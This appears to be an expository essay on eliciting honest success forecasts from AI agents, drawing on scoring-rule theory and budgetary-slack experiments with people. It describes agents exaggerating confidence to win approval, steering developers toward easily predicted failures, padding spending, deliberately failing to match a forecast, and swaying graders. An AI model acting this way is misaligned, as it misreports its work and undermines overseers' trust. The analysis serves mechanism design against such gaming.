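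The reports are still wrong. No agent says 70%, and those that say 80% have true chances of success anywhere from 60% to 80%. If their beliefs are evenly spread over that range, about 30% of their repairs will fail, rather than the 20% their reports imply. The error doesn't affect a developer who uses the number only to approve or refuse repairs, but it does affect a colleague who uses it to plan how much time to keep free for failed ones.

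### What the developer has to know

The raised threshold does not depend on how many good and bad agents there are. To set it, the developer needs to know only her own break-even point, the scoring rule and the value of approval to the agent. This is unusual, because a seller setting a reserve price in an auction normally has to know how buyers' valuations are distributed.

The last number, how much approval is worth to the agent, is hard to know. If it is worth 0.09 and she assumes 0.04, agents with a true chance of success of 50% will pass her 80% threshold. If it is worth 0.01, she will turn away agents with true chances between 60% and 70%, whose work she would have wanted. And if approval is worth more to some agents than to others, there may be no single threshold that sorts them all correctly. A developer who trains the agent herself may have set the weights on accuracy and approval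 and can start from those, but one who rents a finished model has to guess.

She could try to estimate the value from past reports. In the example, honest answers stop at 60% and the next are at 80%. That 20-point gap implies a prize of 0.04, while a 30-point gap would imply 0.09. This works only if the agents respond to the incentive as precisely as the theory assumes. An agent with a stake in later jobs could also hide the gap to keep the threshold low, which would bring back the ratchet effect.

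The prize can also be too large for any threshold to sort the agents. If the break-even point is 60%, an agent at that point loses at most 0.16 by exaggerating, which happens when it claims certainty. If approval is worth 0.25, agents with a true chance of 50% or more will claim certainty, and the developer cannot set a higher threshold. She can still sort them by approving a random 64% of the agents that claim certainty, because this reduces the expected prize from 0.25 to 0.16. However, she then refuses more than a third of the agents she would like to approve.

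Lovén and Tarkoma's model also assumes that each agent knows its chance of success, has one job with a yes-or-no outcome and gives whichever report benefits it most. The developer has to fix her rule beforehand, and the model leaves out any punishment in later jobs. Such punishment would be slow to take effect because overstatement takes many results to detect. The developer would need about 150 results to expose an agent that overstates by 20 points, and about 2,400 for one that overstates by 5 points, according to a formula in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that here allows a 5% risk of error in either direction.

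### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* also models the agent's choice of action. In its model, a helpful agent always picks the most valuable action, a calibrated agent states its true chance of success, and a fully autonomous agent gets approval for everything it does. The paper proves that no agent can have all three properties if, on some jobs, the most valuable action's chance of success is below the approval threshold.

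Suppose the most useful way to repair the date function is to rewrite it completely. The agent expects the rewrite to work half the time, but the developer only approves repairs with an estimated chance of success of at least 80%. If the agent proposes the rewrite and gives its calibrated estimate of 50%, the developer refuses. To win approval, the agent must either claim 80% or propose something less useful, such as adding a warning when a date looks wrong, which it can honestly say has a 90% chance of working. An agent that gives up helpfulness, calibration or approval can keep the other two, provided that the cutoff is sharp and every difficult job has a safe alternative.

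Logically, this result is close to a description of what a threshold does. A developer who sets a threshold wants to refuse some jobs, so she has already decided against full autonomy. The result is more informative when the agent is rewarded for acting without review, because that reward determines which of the other two properties is lost. An agent trained only to pick the most valuable action will exaggerate, while one that can also change its plan may become overly cautious, in which case its reports will look perfectly honest.

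Training can produce the exaggeration even if the agent doesn't reason strategically. If its reports vary a little at random around the honest value, some land above the threshold and earn the extra reward, so training raises the average report. The paper proves this for the Brier score when the random variation is symmetric and can reach the threshold. It also gives a counterexample in which honest reporting can be stable because the limits of 0% and 100% make the variation lopsided.

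The theorem uses a strict definition of calibration, in which every report must equal the true chance of success on that job. Usually calibration means only that stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that 80% of the jobs an agent rates at 80% succeed. An agent with a 70% chance on half its jobs and 95% on the rest could say 82.5% every time. It would pass an ordinary calibration test and clear an 80% threshold on every job, but the developer could not tell the risky jobs from the safe ones.

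### Cancelling the benefit

The developer can instead remove the agents' reason to exaggerate. Boutilier proposed reducing the expert's pay by whatever the expert gains from the decision. In the example, the developer deducts 0.04 from an agent's score each time she approves it. This cancels the agent's gain from approval and leaves only the Brier score, so she can set the threshold at 60%. Boutilier proved that every payment rule that makes such an expert honest is a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision. The developer doesn't have to reveal the threshold, as long as she promises to make the deduction.

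The deduction has to match the value of approval. If approval is worth 0.04 and the developer deducts 0.03, the remaining 0.01 is enough to offset the penalty for exaggerating by up to 10 points. Boutilier derived general limits on how far an expert will misreport when the decision maker knows the benefit only approximately. An expert might also refuse to give a forecast, because it could be approved anyway and avoid the deduction. A developer can prevent this by making the forecast a condition of getting the job.

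Lovén and Tarkoma compare the deduction with the raised threshold and find that the developer approves the same agents either way, as long as the prize is small enough for a threshold to work. The deduction gives her honest estimates but doesn't improve her approvals, so it is worth using only if somebody else relies on the estimates. It also requires control over the agent's reward, which a developer who rents a model usually doesn't have.

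### Charges and audits

When agents compete for a limited number of places, an exaggeration also harms any agent that loses a place because of it. Zhou and colleagues' audited pivot scoring uses the idea behind Groves's scheme to add this harm to Boutilier's deduction. An agent is pivotal if its report changes who gets selected, and its deduction then increases by the value that the displaced agents appeared to offer.

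In a simple example, two agents compete for one place. Agent B reports a 75% chance that its answer is right. Agent A estimates its own chance at 70%, but takes the place by reporting 80%. The coordinator cancels A's benefit from being selected, gives A 1 point if its answer is right, and deducts 0.75 points for displacing B. A can expect to gain 0.70 points and lose 0.75, for a net loss of 0.05. It also loses an expected 0.01 under the Brier score for exaggerating. If the coordinator only cancelled the benefit, A's expected loss from exaggerating would be 0.01.

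The larger loss matters for agents that choose their reports carelessly, because an agent may easily make a mistake that loses it only 0.01. The charge increases the loss from mistakes that change the selection but keeps the loss from harmless ones small. Zhou and colleagues prove that an agent does best by reporting its true belief whatever the others report, so no agent gains by lying alone. The proof doesn't rule out gains from lying together. For example, if B deliberately reported a low chance, A would pay less for the place.

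All these scores require somebody to find out which answers were right, and checking every answer may be impractical. The coordinator can instead check a random tenth of the answers and multiply the resulting scores and credits by ten. An agent's expected score is then the same as if the coordinator checked everything, so its best report does not change. The checks must include answers that the coordinator didn't select, and their timing must not depend on what the agents reported. Rarer checks make individual scores more extreme, which adds noise to training, and they make the agent wait longer before it learns anything.

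The proof assumes that the coordinator knows the full benefit an agent gets from being selected and can express it in the same units as the score. The proof covers benefits that the coordinator controls, such as a larger share of influence on the final answer. If a company gains future customers whenever its agent is selected, the coordinator cannot cancel that benefit without knowing its size.

### Options that nobody tries

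An agent can have a reason to lie even if it gains nothing from any particular decision. Suppose a developer asks it about two repairs, a rewrite with a 60% chance of success and a quick patch with a 10% chance. She carries out the one with the higher stated chance and scores only that forecast, because she never learns what the other would have done. If the agent answers honestly, she chooses the rewrite and the agent expects to lose 0.24. If it says the rewrite has a 5% chance, she chooses the patch and the agent expects to lose 0.09. The agent therefore does better by steering her towards a repair that will probably fail, because the patch's outcome is easier to predict than the rewrite's.

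Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), they showed that a decision maker who asks one agent for predictions cannot always identify and take her preferred action if her scoring rule treats all outcomes alike. The Brier score treats them alike because it gives the same credit for correctly predicting a failure as for correctly predicting a success.

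The computer scientist Yiling Chen and colleagues found a solution in 2011. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) restates their theorem that honest forecasts are strictly best only if the decision is random and every option has some chance of being chosen. The developer could carry out the better-looking repair nine times in ten and the other one time in ten, and divide each score by the probability of the choice she made. A lie about the rewrite would then lower the agent's average score by the same amount whether or not the lie made the rewrite less likely to be chosen.

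This requires her to sometimes choose the option she thinks is worse, an inefficiency that *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) sets out to avoid. In the example, it lowers her success rate from 60% to 55%. With software she may be able to avoid this loss, because she can often test both repairs and merge only one. Random choice also doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate for an agent that benefits from approval itself. Dividing the scores corrects for forecasts that nobody could check, but the agent still gains 0.04 whenever a higher number makes approval more likely.

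*Joint Scoring Rules* offers another solution, which is to ask two forecasters and make each one's payoff its own score minus the other's. Steering the developer towards an easily predicted failure improves both scores, so neither forecaster gains from it, and the developer can always take the best option. The two payoffs add up to zero, so two copies of one model cannot both gain from the same lie, which was possible under Groves's scheme.

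### Separating the forecaster from the doer

The developer can also have a second model make the forecast instead of the agent seeking approval. The second model reads the proposed repair and estimates its chance of success, and its training rewards only accuracy. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* shows that this model does best by reporting honestly, so the developer doesn't need to know how much the agent gains from approval. The argument requires the second model to know as much about the job as the agent does. If it doesn't, its honest forecasts will approve some bad repairs and reject some good ones. The two also need separate rewards, because training them together on their combined score would again reward the forecaster for getting repairs approved.

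Even a separate score is no protection if the agent can influence the grading. An agent might report that all the tests pass, and a grader that reads this may become more likely to call the repair a success. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, argues that advice may shape the decision but must not shape the answer key used to score the adviser. Honest advice survives if

$$\text{margin} > D + 2L\varepsilon$$

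The margin is what an adviser loses by lying when it cannot influence the grader. *D* is the most the adviser can gain from the decision, *L* is how much its reward depends on the grader's verdict, and *ε* measures how far its report can shift the probability of a verdict.

With a margin of 0.10, a prize of 0.04 and pay that varies by 1 point with the verdict, honest reporting remains the agent's best choice if it can shift the verdict by less than 3 percentage points. Making the payments ten times as large while keeping the prize fixed raises this limit to 4.8 percentage points, because the prize matters less. The limit stays below 5 percentage points however large the payments are, because larger payments also make it more profitable to sway the grader. The developer can do more by sending a random half of the jobs to a grader that never sees the report, which halves the agent's influence.

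### When the agent controls the result

An agent that does the work can change the outcome as well as the forecast. Suppose a job needs either 10 or 30 dollars of computing, with equal probability, and the agent learns which only after giving its estimate. It can always spend more than the job needs, for example by running the same tests again. Its developer wants cheap work and accurate estimates, so she sets its loss at 4 points per dollar spent plus the square of its forecast error in dollars.

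| What the agent does | Forecast | Spends on the easy job | Spends on the hard job | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts the mean, works efficiently | 20 | 10 | 30 | 80 + 100 = 180 |
| Forecasts the mean, stretches the easy job | 20 | 18 | 30 | 96 + 52 = 148 |
| Forecasts high, stretches the easy job | 28 | 26 | 30 | 112 + 4 = 116 |

In the last column, the loss for spending comes before the loss for forecast errors. An agent that has forecast 20 dollars and finds that the job needs only 10 can reduce its loss by wasting 8 more. It can reduce its loss further by forecasting 28 from the start, because the cost of the hard job is then also close to the estimate. A score meant to reward accuracy therefore leads to padding, which raises the average cost from 20 to 28 dollars.

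The forecast of 28 is honest because the agent spends 28 dollars on average. It is also more accurate, with an error of 2 dollars on each job instead of 10. Anyone who compared estimates with results would conclude that this agent was the better forecaster. They could detect the waste only by running the agent without a forecast to meet.

A heavier penalty on spending reduces the waste. If the agent loses *k* points for each dollar it spends, stretching gains it an average of (10 − *k*/2)² points. When *k* is 4, that is 64 points, the difference between 180 and 116. The gain disappears when *k* reaches 20, which is the difference in dollars between the hard job and the easy one. Jobs whose costs are harder to predict therefore need a heavier penalty.

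Weitzman's three-rate rule avoids this problem because an agent always loses by wasting a dollar. But the estimate the developer gets is a percentile instead of the mean.

This example is only a calculation, but theorists have studied similar cases. In *Predicting Own Action*, Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014) considered crowdsourcing workers who collect information and must predict their own actions. They proved that accurate declarations require a strictly proper scoring rule, and that a worker's best declaration is self-fulfilling, meaning that the worker then acts in a way that matches it. This suits a requester who mainly needs to know what to expect, but it suits a developer less well if she pays for all the computing.

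The same incentive can reward deliberate failure when an agent forecasts its chance of success. An agent with a 60% chance of repairing the date function has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24 if it forecasts honestly. It has no penalty if it announces a 0% chance and then breaks the function on purpose. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, studied experts who can alter the odds after making a forecast. In the date-function example, a reward of 1 point for success is enough to ensure that the agent never gains by failing, whatever it has forecast. With a reward of only half a point, an agent that has announced a 20% chance still scores better if it fails.

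A forecast can also change the outcome without any further action by the agent. If the developer provides more computing time because the agent gave a high chance of success, the repair becomes more likely to work. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines an honest forecast here as one that is still correct after it is announced. It shows that under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster can generally expect a better score from a forecast that isn't honest in this sense.

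Suppose that each 4-point rise in stated confidence raises the real chance of success by 1 point, and that an agent that says 70% succeeds 70% of the time. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses the same straight-line model. An agent that says 70% is honest and loses 0.21 on average. If it says 80%, the real chance rises to 72.5% and it loses only 0.205. The forecast is 7.5 points too high, but the outcome is more predictable, which lowers the loss by more than the error adds.

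Oesterheld and colleagues measured the effect in 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities. For yes-or-no outcomes, they found scoring rules that make this error as small as desired, but these rules must penalize errors vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

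Keeping the outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast does work. A developer can record what happened after earlier forecasts, train the forecaster to match those records, and repeat the process with new jobs. The forecaster gets no reward for making outcomes easier to predict. For the job that needs 10 or 30 dollars, the developer would train one model to predict the recorded costs and reward a second model for doing the work cheaply. The second model would have no incentive to turn a 10-dollar job into a 26-dollar one.

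## Laboratory experiments with people

Theory can show which report pays best, but only an experiment can show whether people make that report. Accounting researchers have run such experiments since the 1980s, mostly with students. Their great advantage over anybody who studies a real company is that they set up the job themselves, so they can compare a participant's budget with what the participant knew.

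### How researchers measure slack

In the older design, participants propose their own output target, or budget, before doing a production task. Slack is the output they expect minus the budget they propose. In *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization*, Schatzberg and Stevens (2008) paid producers 60 cents a period plus 5 cents for each unit above the budget. A producer who makes 10 units earns 80 cents after proposing a budget of 6, and $1.10 after proposing a budget of zero. Researchers call such a rule slack-inducing because, like the old Soviet bonus, it rewards people for proposing low targets. They compare it with truth-inducing rules like the one Weitzman analysed.

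In the newer design, participants request funds without doing any work. *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (Evans, Hannan and colleagues, 2001) used a "trust contract" that many later experiments copied. *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting* (Church, Hannan and Kuang, 2012) used a typical version. A "division manager" learns the exact cost of production, which is between 4,000 and 6,000 Lira, an experimental currency, and then asks for funds. Headquarters pays any request up to 6,000 Lira, never learns the real cost, and lets the manager keep the difference. If the real cost is 4,800 Lira, a manager who asks for 6,000 keeps 1,200, worth $10, on top of a salary of $8.33.

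Researchers score each request for honesty:

$$\text{honesty} = 1 - \frac{\text{budget} - \text{actual cost}}{\text{highest possible budget} - \text{actual cost}}$$

A manager who asks for the true cost scores 1. One who asks for the highest possible amount, as a manager who cared only about money would, scores 0. A manager with a cost of 4,800 who asks for 5,400 scores 0.5. Managers know their cost for certain, so a padded request can't be the result of a bad forecast.

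### Changing the pay rule

Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) compared a truth-inducing pay scheme with a slack-inducing one. When participants knew more about their own capability than their superior did, they built in significantly less slack under the truth-inducing scheme. When the superior knew as much as they did, slack did not differ significantly between the schemes. This fits the theory, since people have little to hide from a superior who already knows what they can do. A developer who has already timed an agent on a job may therefore gain little from a truth-inducing pay scheme.

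Young (1985) found that participants who disliked risk built more slack, whereas private information made no significant difference. Waller (1988), in *Slack in participative budgeting*, switched participants from a slack-inducing to a truth-inducing scheme and found that slack fell significantly only among those who were neutral about risk. The theory predicts such a difference. AI agents trained for a high average score may resemble the risk-neutral participants, for whom the scheme worked.

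The three-rate rule elicits a percentile rather than an average, so some of the slack these experiments still measure under a truth-inducing scheme may reflect honest estimates.

Chow, Cooper and Haddad (1991) studied ratchets over several periods, using a lower limit on the budget. Church, Hannan and Kuang list this experiment, along with Young's and Waller's, as one where participants departed significantly from strict self-interest.

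*Honesty Is the Best Policy–When There Is Money in It* reports that participants told the truth less often when stronger incentive pay increased the reward for misreporting. Honest peers made them more truthful, but had less influence when the incentive pay was strong. The effectiveness of audits made no significant difference.

People may also lie about their results to meet a target. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, Cadsby, Song and Tapon gave 158 business and economics students seven one-minute rounds of making words from jumbled letters. Another participant marked each student's words, but the students reported their own totals and could overrule the marker. One group earned 40 cents a word, a second earned $3.60 for each round with at least nine words, and a third earned $3.60 for each round in which they placed at or above the 85th percentile of their session.

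All three groups made about the same number of real words, but the group with the nine-word target claimed more than two and a half times as many false ones as either of the others. Its members were more likely to cheat the closer they were to nine. A student with eight words could gain $3.60 from one false word, compared with 40 cents under the piece rate. Students in the target group overruled correct marking to add about four words each over the seven rounds. About one of those four earned them nothing, so some of the false claims may have been innocent.

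Cadsby and colleagues note that the case for piece rates assumes that people feel guilty about cheating. Without guilt, a student on a piece rate has reason to keep exaggerating, because each false word earns another 40 cents, while a student with a target gains nothing by claiming more than nine words. An agent with no reluctance to lie could therefore cheat more under a piece rate than under a target, so a developer who switches from targets to piece rates may not reduce cheating. Under either rule, she should count the results herself.

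### Lying less than pays

Evans and colleagues found that managers often request less than the maximum, even when headquarters will never discover the truth. They concluded that people care about honesty as well as money. But the amount of honesty can be small. In the experiment by Church, Hannan and Kuang, managers who kept any slack for themselves scored 0.19 for honesty on average, taking about $8 of the roughly $10 available.

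Each of these managers was paired with an "assistant" who had no say in the budget. In half of the pairs, the manager and the assistant split the padding equally. The experimenters adjusted salaries and exchange rates so that the manager still earned 83 cents from every 100 Lira of padding. Managers who shared were less honest, with an average score of 0.10, probably because sharing gave them an excuse. Of the 44 managers who shared, 43 assumed that their assistant wanted a padded budget.

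Managers seem to have been influenced more by the excuse than by generosity. In a follow-up, they could keep either half of the slack or 80% of it, and they chose 80% in 78% of cases. In a second experiment, managers were more honest when they knew that the assistant preferred a truthful report. The evidence that sharing reduces honesty is only moderately strong. The reported *p*-value of 0.04 counts only differences in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

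People also respond to the unit they report in. Church, Kuang and Liu (2019), in *The effects of measurement basis and slack benefits on honesty*, asked 81 students to request steel for a factory. Some stated its cost, from $1,000 to $1,500, and others stated its weight, from 1,000 to 1,500 pounds, knowing that headquarters would pay $1 a pound. All of them kept a tenth of the padding. Among students paid in cash, those reporting in pounds scored 0.26 and those reporting in dollars scored 0.07.

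The advantage of pounds disappeared when the students received counters they could exchange in another room for $1 each. Both groups then scored 0.12. The researchers suggest that thinking in dollars draws attention to one's own gain, while the extra step between the lie and the cash makes the lie easier to excuse. Only 19 students reported in pounds for cash, and their scores varied widely, so a few very honest people could account for much of that group's advantage.

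Other experiments changed the social setting. *The Effect of Fairness in Contracting on the Creation of Budgetary Slack* (2003) found that participants whose contract encouraged slack built significantly less of it into their budgets if the contracting process had been fair. In *The Effect of Rankings on Honesty in Budget Reporting* (2014), Sooy, Brown and colleagues ranked participants in several ways, and honesty changed even though the rankings didn't affect pay. Cardinaels, in *Earnings benchmarks, information systems, and their impact on the degree of honesty* (2016), found that participants overstated costs less when their report decided whether the company made a profit or a loss.

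Monitoring managers doesn't always make their reports more honest. Hannan, Rankin and Towry (2006), in *The Effect of Information Systems on Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, propose that managers weigh the benefit of looking honest against the gain from misreporting, and that an information system affects this tradeoff by helping the owner judge how honest they are. But in Cardinaels's experiment, an information system made managers less honest when their report determined whether there was a profit or a loss, and more honest otherwise.

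Pay rules can affect what people regard as wrong. Hobson, Mellon and Stevens asked participants for their moral judgement at the end of a budgeting experiment. Participants whose pay rewarded slack had built a lot of it into their budgets, yet on average they judged significant slack to be unethical, while those paid under a truth-inducing scheme did not. The researchers suggest that the first group saw a moral question because their pay put self-interest in conflict with honesty.

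### A superior who can refuse

Headquarters approves every budget in the trust contract, but few real superiors do. Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008), in *The effect of honesty and superior authority on budget proposals*, asked whether honesty still matters when the superior can turn a budget down. They compared two ways of asking for the same money. If a project brings in 200 dollars and really costs 100, a subordinate can claim that it costs 150, or offer the superior 50 dollars of the proceeds without mentioning the cost. The subordinate gains 50 dollars either way, but only the claim about the cost is a lie.

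Subordinates put less slack in their budgets when they had to state a cost, but this made no difference when a superior could refuse the budget. Questionnaire answers suggested that subordinates then saw the exchange as a negotiation. If this is generally true, moral reluctance to lie does little to reduce slack in the many workplaces where somebody has to approve the budget.

In *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, Douthit and Stevens (2015) suspected that subordinates' wish for fairness had hidden the effect. An honest subordinate hands the project's whole profit to the superior, so a subordinate who wants an even split has to lie to get it. That wish should be weaker when the subordinate can't see what the superior earns. They repeated the experiment with 15 subordinates in each condition, over 20 rounds with changing partners. They hid the superior's starting money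 from half of the subordinates.

When that money was hidden, subordinates who only made an offer took 61% of the available slack, and those who also had to state a cost took 41%. When it was known, the shares were 56% and 49%, a difference too small to be sure of in groups of this size. Douthit and Stevens then let superiors set the subordinates' salaries, and having to state a cost still reduced slack.

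| What changed while the money stayed the same | Slack taken before | Slack taken after |
|---|---|---|
| Manager shares the slack with an assistant (Church, Hannan and Kuang) | 81% | 90% |
| Report in dollars instead of pounds, paid in cash (Church, Kuang and Liu) | 74% | 93% |
| Report in dollars instead of pounds, paid in counters (Church, Kuang and Liu) | 88% | 88% |
| Statement of cost instead of an offer, superior's money hidden (Douthit and Stevens) | 61% | 41% |
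| Statement of cost instead of an offer, superior's money known (Douthit and Stevens) | 56% | 49% |
| Statement of cost instead of an offer, superior sets the salary (Douthit and Stevens) | 66% | 51% |

Part of the effect in the last three rows may come from fear of refusal. For offers of the same size, superiors were more likely to refuse a subordinate who had stated a cost, perhaps to punish a suspected lie. Subordinates who expected this had a financial reason to ask for less. Fear of refusal can't explain the result for final budgets in Rankin and colleagues' experiment, because nobody could refuse those budgets.

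Subordinates took less slack when the superior had set a higher salary, but Douthit and Stevens estimate that each extra dollar of salary reduced slack by only about 40 cents, so higher salaries cost more than they saved.

Schatzberg and Stevens paired 96 MBA students as producers and managers for at least 40 periods in each session. Letting the manager reject the producer's budget by itself cut slack by about half.

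A purely selfish producer would also respond to this threat of rejection, since a rejected budget earns less. But a purely selfish manager would never reject a budget, because even a badly padded project leaves some profit. The threat works because real managers do reject budgets at their own expense, turning down between 18% and 34% of proposals in Douthit and Stevens's experiments. The finding therefore depends on managers' feelings, though producers could be responding to pay alone. A developer can commit to an approval rule in advance instead of relying on such feelings, so this result is more likely than most to apply to AI agents.

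Managers did better, however, by accepting some padded budgets than by refusing them all. Producers also chose in secret how hard to work. High effort raised average output from 6 units to 8 but cost the producer 15 cents more than low effort. With a budget of zero, the two extra units earned the producer only 10 cents, so a selfish producer would choose low effort. Yet managers who tolerated more padding received more effort on average. Their expected pay rose, and the producers' did not fall.

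This exchange of favours was stronger when the same two people stayed together. Producers chose their effort before they heard whether the manager had accepted the budget, so they had to act on what they expected the manager to do. A manager who stayed with the same producer could build a reputation for leniency. An agent that starts each job afresh has no lasting partner, so a developer who allows it slack gets nothing back unless the agent returns favours for some other reason.

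### Competition for funds

In most of these experiments, each subordinate deals one-on-one with a superior. In *Capital rationing, competition, and misrepresentation in budget forecasts*, Brüggen and Luft (2011) instead had one principal divide capital among three agents, each with a single project to propose, and varied how strongly the agents had to compete for the capital. Misrepresentation was higher under moderate competition than under weak or intense competition. Brüggen and Luft infer that checking results afterwards is most valuable when competition is moderate.

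Distortion therefore doesn't always increase when more bidders compete for a job. The same pattern may not hold for AI agents, because it may depend on how people weigh a likely gain against their dislike of lying. An agent trained partly on the accuracy of its forecasts also loses something by lying, but the developer sets the size of that loss, so the level of competition that produces the most distortion could be quite different.

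### From students to agents

An agent that cared only about its score would not need an excuse to misreport, and it would ask for the same amount in pounds as in dollars. It would also take all of the slack in a trust contract, where students took only some. The laboratory results on honesty therefore tell us little about such an agent, except that the human figures overstate how honest it would be. The results on truth-inducing pay, refusal and targets apply more readily, because in those experiments the money itself gives people a reason to change their reports.

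Language models learn from text written by people who disapprove of lying, and developers train many of them to be honest. A model might therefore answer differently when a prompt asks for a statement of fact instead of an offer, even if its reward is the same. Only experiments on models can settle whether this happens, but experimenters can use results from people to decide what to vary.

Participants in the newer experiments know the exact cost, which makes slack easier to measure but limits how well the results apply to uncertain estimates. A manager who knows that the cost is 4,800 can't pass off a padded request as a cautious forecast, as somebody with only a vague idea of the cost could. Estimating a software repair is much closer to the second situation. The researchers also often prevented participants from asking for less than the real cost, so careless mistakes could only add to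 the measured slack.

The stakes were also small. Participants in Douthit and Stevens's first experiment earned about $20, plus a $10 fee for turning up, in sessions of about 45 minutes. If stronger incentives make people less truthful, as *Honesty Is the Best Policy* suggests, managers with a large bonus at stake may be less honest than these students. Managers also have careers and reputations to protect, a concern that laboratory experiments remove by keeping participants anonymous and changing their partners.

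Practice changed behaviour even within a session. In Douthit and Stevens's first experiment, slack was lower in the first five rounds than in the remaining fifteen, mainly because participants were unusually honest in the first two. Schatzberg and Stevens found that producers who set their own budgets learned to build in more slack, and suggest that people who had seen padded budgets while playing the manager came to regard them as normal. Reinforcement learning gives an agent far more practice than students get in one session, so a model that reports honestly at first under a payment rule may stop doing so after training on it.

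## Budgets, forecasts and project estimates in real organisations

In a real company, a manager who pads a budget keeps the true figure private. Researchers therefore either ask managers about their padding or try to infer it from budgets and results.

### Asking managers about their own slack

Schiff and Lewin argued around 1970 that managers use their influence to get padded budgets because these best help them reach their personal goals. Onsi (1973) interviewed people at five large companies, then sent a questionnaire to 132 managers at seven companies and received 107 replies. Schatzberg and Stevens report that 80% of the middle managers in Onsi's sample said they bargained for slack (padding). Top managers had at least a "ballpark" idea of how much slack the budgets contained.

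The 80% is the share of managers who admit to bargaining, and doesn't measure how much they obtained. Onsi's questions also have weaknesses, some of which Ito (2015) points out in *Approaches and Questions to Measurements of Budgetary Slack*. One asked whether slack is useful for things the company has not officially approved, but a manager can think so without creating any. Another asked how often managers protect themselves by submitting a budget they can safely attain. An honest manager might answer "always" if superiors punish every overrun, because a cautious forecast is then reasonable.

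Later researchers studied budget slack, the margin that makes a budget easier to meet. Van der Stede (2000) sent questionnaires to 341 heads of business units in large diversified companies based in Belgium and received 153 usable replies. According to a summary by Taylor (2004), units under tight budget control had less slack, as Merchant (1985) had found, but more short-term thinking. Units that had done well in the past had looser control and more slack. Dunk (1993) expected the most slack where managers took part in budgeting, knew more than their superiors and were judged against the budget. But in his sample of 72 from manufacturers in Sydney, slack was lower under that combination.

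Merchant and Manzoni (1989) interviewed the heads of 54 profit centres in 12 North American companies and asked each how likely it had seemed, when the budget was approved, that they would meet it. Most had targets they were likely to reach, although textbooks of the time recommended targets with less than an even chance of being met. Ito doubts that this amounts to slack, because a manager with a record of success may be confident about a hard target, and some of those who gave high probabilities said they had to work very hard.

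The superiors in that study knew that the targets were easy and saw advantages in them, such as more predictable profits and less need to interfere. Similarly, Davila and Wouters (2005) found that one company knowingly allowed more slack at four distribution centres when they were busy, so that managers could also attend to goals other than cost. *The Situational and Control Determinants of Business Units' Slack* (2015) cites a study of an Egyptian oil company whose managers saw slack as risk management, not cheating. Padding that everyone knows about and accepts is closer to a reserve than a lie, but it still makes the budget a less reliable forecast for anyone who doesn't know how large the padding is.

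Managers' answers also agree poorly with the accounts. In *An examination of budget slack within an expectancy theory framework*, Leavins (1987) surveyed 168 department heads at 30 companies in Houston and compared their answers with a measure of slack from published accounts. The correlation was 0.22, which could easily be chance in a sample of 30 companies. The link between budgets and rewards was still the factor most strongly related to slack.

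A recent Japanese study, described in the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, relies less on managers' own accounts of padding. It compares survey answers from listed companies with their published earnings forecasts and actual results. Where lower-level managers had more say in budgets, top managers' forecasts were more often too pessimistic. The chance of a pessimistic forecast was about three percentage points higher for each extra point on a seven-point scale of participation. The link was stronger where lower-level managers' pay depended closely on performance, which would fit with padding in the budgets carrying through to the forecasts. But companies choose how much say to give their managers, and those that give more may differ in other ways.

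### Paying managers against their own targets

*An empirical examination of goals and performance-to-goal* (Anderson, Dekker and Sedatole, 2010) follows 61 stores of an American retailer over ten quarters. At first, the sales goals came from statistical forecasts based mainly on past sales. In the sixth quarter, the company introduced a bonus for performance against the goals and let store managers take part in setting the goals. The goals then fell and became better predictors of sales.

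Part of this accuracy came from new information included in the goals, and the rest came from managers who met their goals but did not beat them. After adjusting for store and market conditions, Anderson and colleagues found that goals had fallen by 0.49 and sales by 0.43, from averages of about 3.9, in units disguised to protect the company. Most of the drop in goals therefore had a matching drop in sales. The goals would look accurate whether the managers had foreseen a weak market or had secured low goals and stopped trying to sell more once they reached them.

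The differences between managers are more informative. After the bonus began, managers who had run a store for longer got lower goals, and they probably knew more that their superiors didn't. Managers further from retirement, who had more years of bonuses ahead, also got lower goals. Long-serving managers weren't simply worse at the job, because among the 45 managers whose superiors had rated them, the more competent ones got higher goals. These results are consistent with managers using private information to get easier goals, although a manager who knows the store well may also have good reasons to correct an over-optimistic forecast. Tests for a ratchet effect found none.

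The retailer's managers gained from a low goal and lost nothing by it, but under Gonik's version of the three-rate rule at IBM in Brazil, a low forecast cost sales staff money. Gonik described the scheme in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1978, and Chen calls it perhaps the best-known way to get salespeople both to reveal what they know and to work hard. Gonik's account is good evidence that a large company can run such a scheme, but weaker evidence that the forecasts became more honest, because he was judging his own invention and a salesperson paid for matching a forecast can also adjust sales to match it.

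### Estimates that win approval

Planners who want a railway built have a reason to understate its cost. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the estimates used in deciding to build 258 transport projects, worth $90 billion, with their final costs. About nine in ten cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%. If the estimates were just difficult to make, roughly as many should have been too high as too low, and planners should have improved with experience, but they hadn't improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that error could not explain the pattern and the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying".

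According to an early reply in Access Magazine, some people falsify figures, but most of those who promote low costs and high ridership are sincere believers who consider themselves honest professionals. The lack of improvement in estimates doesn't rule this out, because a large project can take a decade, and the estimator may have moved on before anybody knows the final cost. Agencies may also prefer to hire consultants whose figures they like, which would keep optimists in business without anyone lying.

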